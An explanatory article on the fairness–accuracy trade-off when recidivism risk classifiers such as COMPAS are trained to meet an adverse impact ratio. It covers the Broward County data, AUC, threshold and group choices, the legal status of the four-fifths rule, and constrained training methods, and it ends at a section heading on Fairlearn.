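# The Fairness–Accuracy Trade-off When Recidivism Risk Classifiers Are Trained to Meet an Adverse Impact Ratio

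## Recidivism risk classifiers and how their accuracy is measured

A recidivism risk classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to offend again, and labels the people with the highest estimates as high risk. Judges, prison staff and parole boards consult such models in the United States and several other countries. In US data, the models often label a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high risk. A developer can limit this difference by requiring, during training, that the share of people not labeled high risk in either group be at least a set fraction of the share in the other. This usually makes the model somewhat worse at ranking people by risk. Many experiments on this trade-off use the same records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and report the loss in either accuracy or AUC, a measure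 of how well a model ranks people.

### Inputs, predictions and decisions

The inputs, mostly from administrative records, are age, current charges, criminal history, and sometimes employment and schooling. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that the tools leave race out. They typically include age, however, which correlates with race in US criminal data. Most tools in use add up points or apply a regression formula. The review found only one deployed system that uses more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

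What a tool predicts varies. It may be a new arrest, a new conviction, a return to prison or a missed court date, and the choice matters for any comparison between groups. The decisions vary too:

- Bail. The Public Safety Assessment gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for new criminal activity before trial. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted it, according to Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*.
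- Sentencing. Wisconsin judges may consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, under a 2016 ruling of the state's supreme court that requires warnings about the tool's limits.
- Parole and prison conditions. Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe its 43 features, of which 20 cannot change (such as age at first offending) and 23 can (such as education). It predicts a return to prison under a new sentence within five years.
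- Early release. US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN. People in its lower-risk grouping can earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of programme participation.

People still make bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so a difference in how often a tool flags two groups does not necessarily lead to an equal difference in how often judges detain them.

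### The Broward County data

Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In Broward County, pretrial staff complete a questionnaire of more than 130 items with the defendant, usually on the day the defendant is jailed or the day after. The software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

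ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation built its dataset. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and birth dates to county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. A person counts as a recidivist if the records show an arrest for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a hearing do not count. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had a wrong match.

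The resulting two-year file has 7,214 rows and 53 columns, as the data-analysis case study *Predicting Crime* notes. Researchers who train their own models on it typically use age, sex, the number of prior offences and whether the charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. The file contains the COMPAS scores but not the questionnaire answers, so a model trained on it is a new classifier rather than a corrected version of COMPAS.

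Two versions of the sample circulate. The full file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives base rates (the share of each group recorded as reoffending) of 51% and 39%. A smaller version leaves out people whose COMPAS assessment has no matching charge within 30 days. The course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* works through that version, treating a score of 5 or more as high risk:

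| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,175 | 2,103 |
| Base rate | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| Flag rate | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| False positive rate | 42.3% | 22.0% |
| False negative rate | 28.5% | 49.6% |

These base rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people screened too late for a two-year follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one. Removing those 998 lowers the overall recidivism rate in the full file from 45.1% to 36.2%. Many later papers use the uncorrected file, so their base rates overstate recidivism in the county.

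### The score, the flag and the errors

The table depends on how the analyst converts scores into flags. A model outputs a score, such as a probability of 0.35 or a COMPAS decile of 6. The flag is the yes-or-no label that results from comparing the score with a threshold. COMPAS classifies scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and ProPublica counted both medium and high as a flag. Another analyst could flag only the high band and obtain different figures from the same scores in every row below the base rate row.

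The share of a group with the flag is its flag rate, and the rest is its favourable rate. Two kinds of error follow from the flag:

- The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the classifier nevertheless flagged.
- The false negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend whom the classifier did not flag.

A lower threshold raises the false positive rate and lowers the false negative rate. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is, which cannot be determined from the data. ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe centred on the racial gaps in these two rates.

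The flag rate of a group follows from its base rate and its error rates:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For Black defendants in the table, this gives a flag rate of 0.523 × 0.715 + 0.477 × 0.423 = 0.576. Barenstein's 998 extra recidivists inflate the base rate in this formula, and therefore the flag rate. They cannot affect the false positive rate, which involves only people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that they hardly change the false negative rate.

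The adverse impact ratio is the lower of two groups' favourable-outcome rates divided by the higher. In the table, COMPAS leaves 42.4% of Black defendants and 66.9% of white defendants unflagged, so its ratio is 0.424 / 0.669, or about 0.63.

### Working out AUC on six people

Plain accuracy, the share of people whom a classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide when most people do not reoffend. For people released in 2019, the RisCanvi classifier was right 71.5% of the time, but it missed 84.3% of those who returned to prison. A rule that flagged nobody would have been about as accurate, since 71% of the people released did not return.

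AUC avoids this problem by ignoring the threshold altogether. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Take six invented people from two groups:

| Person | Group | Score | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue | 9 | Yes |
| B | Blue | 7 | No |
| C | Green | 6 | Yes |
| D | Green | 4 | Yes |
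| E | Blue | 4 | No |
| F | Green | 1 | No |

Three people reoffended (A, C and D) and three did not (B, E and F), which makes nine pairs of one person from each group. A outscores B, E and F, for 3 points. C outscores E and F but not B, for 2. D outscores F, ties with E and scores below B, for 1.5. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUC is 0.72. A score with no information would have an average AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

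AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It plots the share of reoffenders flagged against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from above the top score to the bottom one. With a threshold of 9, the classifier flags one reoffender in three and no one else. At 7 it also flags B, a false positive. At 6 it adds C, at 4 it adds D and E together, and at 1 it flags everyone. The area under the line through these points is 13/18, again 0.72.

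### AUC belongs to the score, the ratio to one threshold

For the same six people, changing the threshold changes the adverse impact ratio but not the AUC. At a threshold of 5, the classifier flags A, B and C. This leaves one of the three Blue people and two of the three Green people unflagged, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.50. At a threshold of 8, the classifier flags only A. This leaves two of the three Blue people and all three Green people unflagged, so the ratio is 0.67. The AUC is 0.72 at both thresholds because the scores are the same.

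AUC depends on the whole score, while the adverse impact ratio also depends on the threshold chosen, so a reported ratio is incomplete without its threshold. A developer could reach a perfect ratio of 1 by setting the threshold so high that nobody is flagged, which would leave AUC unchanged but make the classifier useless. AUC falls only when the order of the scores gets worse, which can happen when a classifier is trained under a bound on the ratio.

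The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that the Department of Justice had earlier moved the cut-offs between the risk levels in PATTERN, the tool used in federal prisons, and that this reduced the tool's racial impact. The review computes AUC from the total score but error rates from the risk grouping, so moving the cut-offs can change the error rates but not the AUC.

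Some software will compute an AUC from the flags instead of the scores, which usually gives a lower value. For the six people with a threshold of 5, it is 0.67 instead of 0.72. ProPublica's figures show the same effect on real data. They use concordance, a measure closely related to AUC that accounts for the timing of arrests, which was 66.4% with COMPAS's ten-point scores but 63.6% with its three risk bands. A developer who compares an AUC from an unconstrained model's scores with one from a constrained model's flags will overstate how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

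AUC also doesn't measure calibration. A model is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% reoffend, and likewise for other predicted risks. Halving every prediction would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUC. Fairness research often uses a version of calibration that compares groups. In Chouldechova's definition, a score is well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend regardless of group. COMPAS comes close to meeting this definition for Black and white defendants.

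AUC also does not measure how often a flag is correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are correct if half the population reoffends, about 25% if a tenth does, and about 10% if 3% does. The exact shares depend on the threshold, but at any threshold they fall as reoffending becomes rarer. This matters most for tools that predict violent crime, which is rarer than rearrest in general.

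### Training data and held-out data

A developer fits a model to training data, which are the records of people whose outcomes the fitting procedure uses. Any measure computed on those same records tends to make the model look better than it would on new people, because the model has partly fit chance patterns in them. Developers therefore usually set aside some people's records, called held-out data, and measure AUC, error rates and the adverse impact ratio only on those. The train–test gap is the difference between a measure's value on the training data and its value on the held-out data.

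In *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) trained a neural network on data from 8,230 people from Broward County and tested it on 2,213 others. On the test group, its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the COMPAS score.

A stricter test holds out people from a later period, because a deployed tool is always applied to people who come after those in its training data. Singh and Castillo trained models on earlier releases from Catalan prisons and tested them on releases in 2019. For CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders labelled correctly) fell from 78.1% in training to 70.7% in the test. The false positive rate changed much more, rising from 26.2% to 46.6%.

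Some of this is probably due to the training data, which for releases from 2015 to 2018 included only people who had already returned to prison, because nobody could yet confirm who would stay out for five years. A model trained on too many recidivists will tend to flag too many people. Still, the example is a warning for anyone who has to meet an adverse impact ratio, because that ratio, like the false positive rate, depends on where scores fall relative to a threshold.

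### What current tools reach

Most tools in use have an AUC between 0.6 and 0.8. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73, and another of nine sentencing tools with values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The same tool's AUC can vary from place to place. For the Public Safety Assessment, Severson and colleagues cite values of 0.67 to 0.70 in Kentucky but 0.58 to 0.69 in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, where the violence flag had the lowest value.

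PATTERN's AUCs are at the upper end of the range for recidivism risk classifiers. The National Institute of Justice tested it on 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019, a later group than earlier validations used, and found AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 using each person's last assessment before release. The AUCs were 0.709 to 0.748 using the first assessment in prison, so more recent information about a person improves accuracy.

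Northpointe's rule of thumb, which ProPublica quotes, treats an AUC of 0.70 or above as satisfactory and one of 0.60 to 0.70 as low to moderate. These levels help put in context the accuracy a tool loses when it must meet an adverse impact ratio. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a tenth of a tool's advantage over guessing.

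## Defining the ratio and choosing the bound

The adverse impact ratio of 0.63 for COMPAS depends on which outcome counts as favourable, which groups the analyst compares and which threshold turns scores into flags. A developer who trains a new classifier makes the same choices and also sets the bound, the smallest ratio the trained model may have. Many papers use 0.8, a figure from US employment rules that has never applied to criminal justice tools.

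### Which outcome counts as favourable

In recidivism prediction, the favourable outcome is a negative prediction, meaning the person is not flagged as high-risk. This is easy to get wrong because the usual formulas come from hiring, where a positive prediction means a job.

Responsibly's *Fairness Analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica*, a worked example for a Python fairness toolkit, gives a difference of 0.245 between Black and white defendants and a ratio of 1.74. Those two numbers imply the flag rates already given, about 0.58 for Black defendants and 0.33 for white defendants, although the toolkit's output has them under the heading "acceptance_rate". Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a different answer for favourable rates than for flag rates:

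- Ratio of favourable rates: 0.424 / 0.669 = 0.63
- Ratio of flag rates: 0.331 / 0.576 = 0.57

In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, Yuan and Wang (2024) audited COMPAS with software that treated a flag as the favorable outcome. The software divided the flag rate of Black defendants by the flag rate of everyone else, got 1.81, and recorded a pass because 1.81 is greater than 0.8. COMPAS therefore passed the disparate impact test by flagging Black defendants more often. The same audit recorded a failure on the difference between the two rates, which was 0.26 against a limit of 0.2. Yuan and Wang noticed the contradiction, explained that a positive label is a disadvantage in this setting, and left the ratio out of the rest of their analysis.

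Yuan and Wang could have kept it by switching the label. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) does this with the COMPAS data, making "not a recidivist" the positive outcome. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) likewise counts a low-risk assessment as favourable. With the label switched, Yuan and Wang's figures imply a ratio of about 0.62, which clearly fails.

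Always dividing the lower rate by the higher would also have changed their 1.81 to 0.55, which fails. But this only hides the wrong label. At some thresholds, a classifier can still pass on flag rates while failing badly on favourable rates.

### Which groups to compare

Yuan and Wang compared Black defendants with everyone else, while the Responsibly example compares them with white defendants. The example's file covers 6,172 people of all races, and its counts show how much the comparison group matters. With a score of 5 or more as the flag, the ratio for Black defendants is:

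- 0.63 against white defendants
- 0.61 against everyone else
- 0.59 against Hispanic defendants
- 0.53 against the 343 people whose race the file lists as "Other"

The employment rule behind the 0.8 figure compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. In this file that is "Other", with 80% unflagged. Applying the rule to every group would also produce a ratio of 0.34 for Native American defendants, but the file has only 11 of them, so one or two different scores would change that ratio greatly. Barach keeps only the two largest groups, which avoids this problem but means the bound does not protect the smaller groups.

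### At which threshold

The next table uses the same file's counts of Black and white defendants at each COMPAS score.

| Scores flagged | Black flag rate | White flag rate | Difference | Ratio of favourable rates | Ratio of flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 88.5% | 71.2% | 0.173 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 to 10 | 57.6% | 33.1% | 0.245 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 7 to 10 | 37.4% | 16.0% | 0.214 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
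| 8 to 10 | 26.6% | 10.6% | 0.160 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 10 only | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.048 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

As the threshold rises, the ratio of favourable rates climbs towards 1 and the ratio of flag rates falls. On favourable rates, COMPAS fails a bound of 0.8 if a medium score counts as a flag. It passes if only a high score does, even though Black defendants are then 2.5 times as likely as white defendants to be flagged. The top row shows the opposite case, where every score above 1 counts as a flag. COMPAS then narrowly passes on flag rates, but its ratio of favourable rates is only 0.40.

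The developer can fix the threshold, or the total share of people flagged, before applying the bound, so that a model can't meet the bound just by moving its threshold. The natural threshold is the score at which a judge or prison would treat someone differently. A tool with three risk bands has two such thresholds and so two ratios.

### Ratio or difference

Some developers limit the difference between two groups' rates instead of their ratio. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, asked five sets of authors why they had trained their models under one of these limits rather than the other. All five had used the difference because earlier papers had.

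The two measures have a simple relationship. If the ratio gap is 1 minus the ratio, then:

ratio gap = difference / larger rate

For COMPAS at the usual threshold, the two groups' favourable rates differ by 0.245. Dividing that by the larger rate, 0.669, gives a ratio gap of 0.37, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.63. With flag rates, the difference is still 0.245, but the larger rate is 0.576, so the ratio gap is 0.43. This is why Yuan and Wang's mistake affected their ratio but not their difference.

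The larger rate is never more than 1, so the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A bound of 0.8 on the ratio therefore keeps the difference to 0.2 or less. (At one point the paper has this inequality backwards. A limit on the ratio gap guarantees the same limit on the difference, or a looser one, but not a tighter one.)

A limit on the difference does not guarantee a limit on the ratio. Favourable rates of 0.20 and 0.02 differ by only 0.18, but their ratio is 0.1. Yeh and colleagues give the example of false positive rates of 2% and 1%, where the difference is a negligible one percentage point but one group faces twice the risk of being wrongly flagged.

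The problem mostly disappears when both rates are well above zero. If the lower rate is at least a and the rates differ by d, the ratio is at most d / (a + d) below 1. When both favourable rates are at least 0.4, as they are for COMPAS at the usual threshold, a difference of at most 0.1 guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8.

Yeh and colleagues also tested the relationship on the COMPAS data, using 1.5 million logistic regression models with random parameters. When they removed race and its proxies from the inputs, the differences in error rates shrank, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A model could therefore meet a limit on the difference without any correction. They recommend using the ratio unless there is a specific reason to prefer the difference in a given application.

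Their experiments covered error rates and accuracy rather than flag rates, and their argument is strongest for rates near zero. In recidivism prediction, flag rates are often near zero, while favourable rates rarely are. When only a score of 10 is flagged, the favourable rates have a ratio of 0.95 and a difference of 0.05, so both measures make the groups look nearly equal even though Black defendants are flagged three times as often. For a tool that flags few people, it makes sense to report the ratio of flag rates as well.

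### Where 0.8 comes from

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, can prohibit such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, a principle known as disparate-impact liability.

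In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines include the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Briscoe and Gebremedhin describe the rule as an initial screening tool. An employer whose test falls short can still defend it under the Guidelines with evidence that it is valid for the job. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 in training is stricter, because it rules out every model below that ratio, however well the model predicts.

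The Guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar opportunities, not bail, sentencing or parole. Yuan and Wang found no formal guide to setting a limit for their COMPAS audit, so they borrowed 0.8. Using 0.8 in recidivism research is a convention, and a developer who picks 0.7 or 0.9 does not depart from any legal standard for these tools.

### The legal position since April 2025

Even in employment, the rule's legal position has weakened. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact parts of the regulations under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. These regulations are the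 most relevant to recidivism tools of those affected, since state and local justice agencies often receive federal grants. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. In the office's view, unequal effects matter only where they point to likely intentional discrimination. The office objects mainly to the evidence that the Guidelines demand from employers and does not discuss the four-fifths rule itself. As the National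 Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, the opinion does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

The opinion described the Guidelines as still in effect, but according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. The rescission would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines, though the Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to them from federal personnel rules.

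A public agency that trains a classifier to meet a bound on the adverse impact ratio between racial groups may now face more legal risk from using the bound than from having a ratio below 0.8. In an opinion on employment, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Training a model until the outcomes of two racial groups reach a set ratio arguably has that purpose. The opinion is not a court ruling and concerns only employment, but it relies on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments generally.

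It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. The Court did not decide whether a real threat of liability could justify discarding the results under the Constitution.

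### How strict to make the bound

Without a legal figure to follow, a developer can start from the ratio of the unconstrained model. If that is 0.63, a bound of 0.6 changes nothing, while a bound of 1 requires equal favourable rates. For the Black and white defendants in the COMPAS file, with a score of 5 or more as the flag, there are several ways to reach 0.8:

- remove the flag from 354 of the 1,829 Black defendants who have it
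- add a flag to 293 of the 1,407 white defendants who lack it
- remove about 160 flags from Black defendants and add the same number to white defendants

The ratio is about 0.8 in each case, but the number of people flagged is very different, which is another reason to fix the total share flagged in advance. With the first method, each 0.1 increase in the bound removes the flag from about 212 more Black defendants. In training, the developer chooses these people only indirectly, through a fitting procedure that adjusts the scores, usually with a smooth surrogate in place of the ratio.

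A perfect predictor, one that flagged exactly the people recorded as reoffending, would leave 47.7% of Black defendants and 60.9% of white defendants in this file unflagged, a ratio of 0.78. It would fail a bound of 0.8 despite making no errors by the recorded outcomes. In the larger ProPublica file, with base rates of 51% and 39%, it would just pass. If the records are right about who reoffended, any classifier that meets a bound above the perfect predictor's ratio must make some errors.

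Briscoe and Gebremedhin raise a related objection, that the ratio does not account for what each group's outcomes would justify. For each group, their alternative, the Objective Fairness Index, subtracts the share who did not reoffend from the share who received a favourable prediction, then compares the results. The share of Black defendants whom COMPAS leaves unflagged is 5.3 percentage points lower than the share who did not reoffend. For white defendants it is 6.0 points higher, so the gap between the groups is 0.11. Briscoe and Gebremedhin treat this gap as evidence of bias, although it is well inside the limit of 0.3 that they derive for the index. They advise a tighter limit for recidivism, so using the index also requires a judgement about how strict the limit should be. The index is also affected by any errors in the arrest records, which the adverse impact ratio does not use.

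## Training a classifier under the bound

After choosing the favourable outcome, the groups, the threshold and the bound, a developer still has to find a model that meets the bound and ranks people as well as possible. Ordinary training methods cannot do this directly, because the adverse impact ratio is calculated by counting people on either side of a threshold. Researchers have developed several workarounds, which differ most in what they guarantee about the finished model's ratio.

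### The constrained problem

Let b and w be the favourable rates of Black and white defendants in the training data, and let r be the bound. The developer wants to:

minimise the loss, subject to b ≥ r × w and w ≥ r × b

There are two inequalities because either group could have the lower rate. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the recorded outcomes. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, uses the log loss. For each person, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that person's recorded outcome.

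A developer who will report AUC can also train for it more directly, by comparing pairs of people, one who reoffended and one who did not. If the first has score s and the second has score t, a common loss is log(1 + exp(t − s)), which shrinks as s rises relative to t. The Black and white defendants in the smaller COMPAS file form about 6.9 million such pairs, so a developer would train on a random sample. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes an approximation that divides the ROC curve into slices by false positive rate and finds the best threshold for each slice. Most fairness methods minimise log loss or the number of errors instead, so they may not reach the highest AUC possible under the bound.

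Training usually uses gradient descent, which makes small changes to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This doesn't work for the ratio, which changes in jumps. For the six invented people used earlier to work out AUC, every threshold above 4 and up to 6 flags the same three people, so the ratio stays at 0.50. Just above 6, it drops to 0.33. As Cotter and colleagues point out, the gradient of such a function is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change the parameters.

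The constraint is also non-convex. In a convex problem, any blend of two acceptable models is acceptable, and a solver can reach the best model by always moving in a direction that lowers the loss. With a bound of 0.5, thresholds of 5 and 8 are acceptable for the six people, with ratios of 0.50 and 0.67, but the threshold halfway between them, 6.5, has a ratio of 0.33 and fails.

### Limiting a covariance

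Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, avoid both problems by limiting a different quantity, the covariance between group membership and the score:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄) × d ≤ c

Here N is the number of people, z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and z̄ is the average of z. The signed distance d measures how far a person is from the decision boundary, and its sign shows which side they are on. In logistic regression, d is the weighted sum of features, so the covariance changes smoothly with the model's parameters and the problem is convex. The developer picks a limit c, solves the problem, and measures the ratio, then tightens c and repeats until the ratio reaches the bound. The model uses each person's race during training but not when it scores someone new.

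The solver is certain to find the lowest loss for a given c, but this says little about the ratio. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show that the covariance is just the difference between the groups' average distances, multiplied by a constant:

covariance = (N₁ × N₀ / N²) × (average d in group 1 − average d in group 0)

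Two groups can have the same average d but very different shares of people above the threshold. Suppose each group has ten people, and people with a positive d are flagged. In one group, nine people are at +1 and one is at −9. In the other, nine are at −1 and one is at +9. Both averages are 0, so the covariance is 0 and the model satisfies any limit c. But the favourable rates are 10% and 90%, a ratio of 0.11. With larger groups, the same construction can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 0.

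Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a covariance of zero does not imply equal rates, so they call the covariance a proxy. They also state that equal rates imply a covariance near zero in a large sample, but this is not true in general. If half of each group is at −1, and the other half is at +1 in one group and at +5 in the other, the rates are equal but the averages are 0 and 2. A tight limit on the covariance would rule out this model even though its adverse impact ratio is 1.

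The proxy works better when the groups' scores have similar shapes. In the journal version of *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) tested it on 4,000 simulated people with features drawn from normal distributions. Without a limit, logistic regression accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other, a ratio of 0.45. Two successively tighter limits raised the ratio to 0.71 and then 0.98, while accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.82 and then 0.74. Criminal records are more skewed because a few people have very many prior offences. These people can raise a group's average without changing how many of its members are flagged.

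The 2017 paper also gives a reverse formulation, in which the developer limits how far the loss may rise above that of the unconstrained model, then minimises the covariance. This suits an agency that knows how much accuracy it can give up but has no particular ratio in mind. A version with a separate limit for each person can keep people the unconstrained model did not flag from being flagged.

### Setting limits on each group's rate

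Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, work with the rates themselves. They replace the ratio bound with a series of problems, each of which requires every group's rate to lie between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit. The developer chooses a small step e, and problem number i has these limits:

lower limit = (i − 1) × e, upper limit = i × e / r

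With a bound of 0.8 and a step of 0.01, there are 80 problems. Problem 50 requires each group's favourable rate to be between 0.49 and 0.625, and problem 80 requires it to be between 0.79 and 1. The algorithm solves all 80 and keeps the model with the fewest errors. No model that meets the bound makes fewer errors than this one, because every such model also fits the limits of at least one of the problems.

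The result satisfies:

lower rate ≥ r × higher rate − e

The ratio can fall short of the bound by at most e divided by the higher rate. If the higher favourable rate is 0.6, the ratio is at least 0.783. The guarantee is much weaker when the higher rate is near zero. A developer who applied the same method to flag rates, with a higher rate of 0.05, could be sure only that the ratio is at least 0.6.

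To solve each problem, the algorithm adjusts the score. With "did not reoffend" as the positive outcome, it leaves a person unflagged if this quantity is above zero:

P(did not reoffend) − 0.5 + Σ λ × P(group) / (group's share of the population)

The sum runs over the groups, and each group has its own λ, which the algorithm finds by solving a convex problem. If race is an input to the model, P(group) is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others, so the adjustment is a group offset, a constant that depends only on the person's race. If race is not an input, the adjustment depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group, given their other features.

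These probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee on new people from the same population is weaker by a further term, equal to twice the largest error that the estimates cause in any group's rate. The developer does not know how large that error is. On a dataset of US incomes called Adult, Celis and colleagues reached higher ratios than the covariance method but with lower accuracy, which they attribute to the simple model they used for the probabilities. Accuracy stayed above 75%, but a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 75.6% of the time on Khatti and colleagues' training portion of Adult.

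The series of problems is not strictly necessary for favourable rates, because the inequality b ≥ r × w is already linear in the two rates. Celis and colleagues give a separate algorithm for such cases. The series matters more for ratios such as the share of flags that are correct, whose denominator depends on the classifier's decisions.

### Raising a multiplier until the bound holds

Lagrangian training adds the violation of the bound to the loss, multiplied by a number λ called the multiplier:

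loss + λ × (r × w − b)

This assumes that Black defendants have the lower favourable rate. The general version has a second multiplier for the opposite case. Training then alternates between the model and the multiplier:

1. Set λ to 0 and train the model as usual.
2. Compute the violation, r × w − b. For COMPAS's own flags and a bound of 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.669 − 0.424 = 0.111.
3. Add a fraction of the violation to λ, without letting λ go below 0.
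4. Retrain the model with the new λ and return to step 2.

While the ratio is below the bound, λ rises and pushes the model harder to leave Black defendants unflagged. Once the ratio is above the bound, the violation is negative and λ falls. If training converges, λ settles where the ratio equals the bound, or at 0 if the unconstrained model already passes.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed that a developer can do the retraining with any learning method that accepts weighted data. The multiplier gives a small credit for every Black defendant left unflagged and a small charge for every white defendant left unflagged. Combined with the ordinary cost of 1 for an error, these produce a weight for each person. With the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants in the COMPAS file, a bound of 0.8 and a λ of 0.1, the costs are:

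| | Cost if flagged | Cost if not flagged | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, reoffended | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Black, did not reoffend | 1 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| White, reoffended | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each defendant's weight is the difference between the penalties for flagging and not flagging them. Missing a Black defendant who reoffended counts for less than missing a white defendant who did, and wrongly flagging a Black defendant counts for more than wrongly flagging a white one. If λ rose above about 0.5, flagging white defendants who did not reoffend would carry a smaller penalty than leaving them unflagged, and the method would relabel them as reoffenders in the training data.

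Agarwal and colleagues update the multipliers with exponentiated gradient, a rule that keeps a running total of each constraint's violations and sets its multiplier according to the exponential of that total, under an overall cap. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes this as increasing the weight of the most violated constraints. The final classifier is a random mixture of all the models trained along the way. On the training data, its error is close to the lowest any mixture can reach under the constraints.

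That result assumes that the learning method finds the best possible classifier for each set of weights, which logistic regression and decision trees generally do not. It also depends on the cap. In Cotter and colleagues' version of the theorem, the largest average violation is at most the solver's tolerance divided by the difference between the cap and the multipliers' average total, so the theorem guarantees very little when that total is close to the cap.

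Neural networks are harder to train under the bound because they learn by gradient descent, and the violation has no useful gradient. A surrogate, such as an S-shaped curve, can replace the count, but training then enforces the bound on the surrogate's ratio instead of the real one. Cotter and colleagues use the surrogate only to update the model. They update the multiplier with the real count, so it keeps rising while the real ratio is too low. Their theorem guarantees that the resulting mixture nearly meets the real bound on average. However, the mixture's loss is only guaranteed to be close to the lowest among models that meet the surrogate bound, which may be stricter than necessary.

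### The ratio option in Fairlearn

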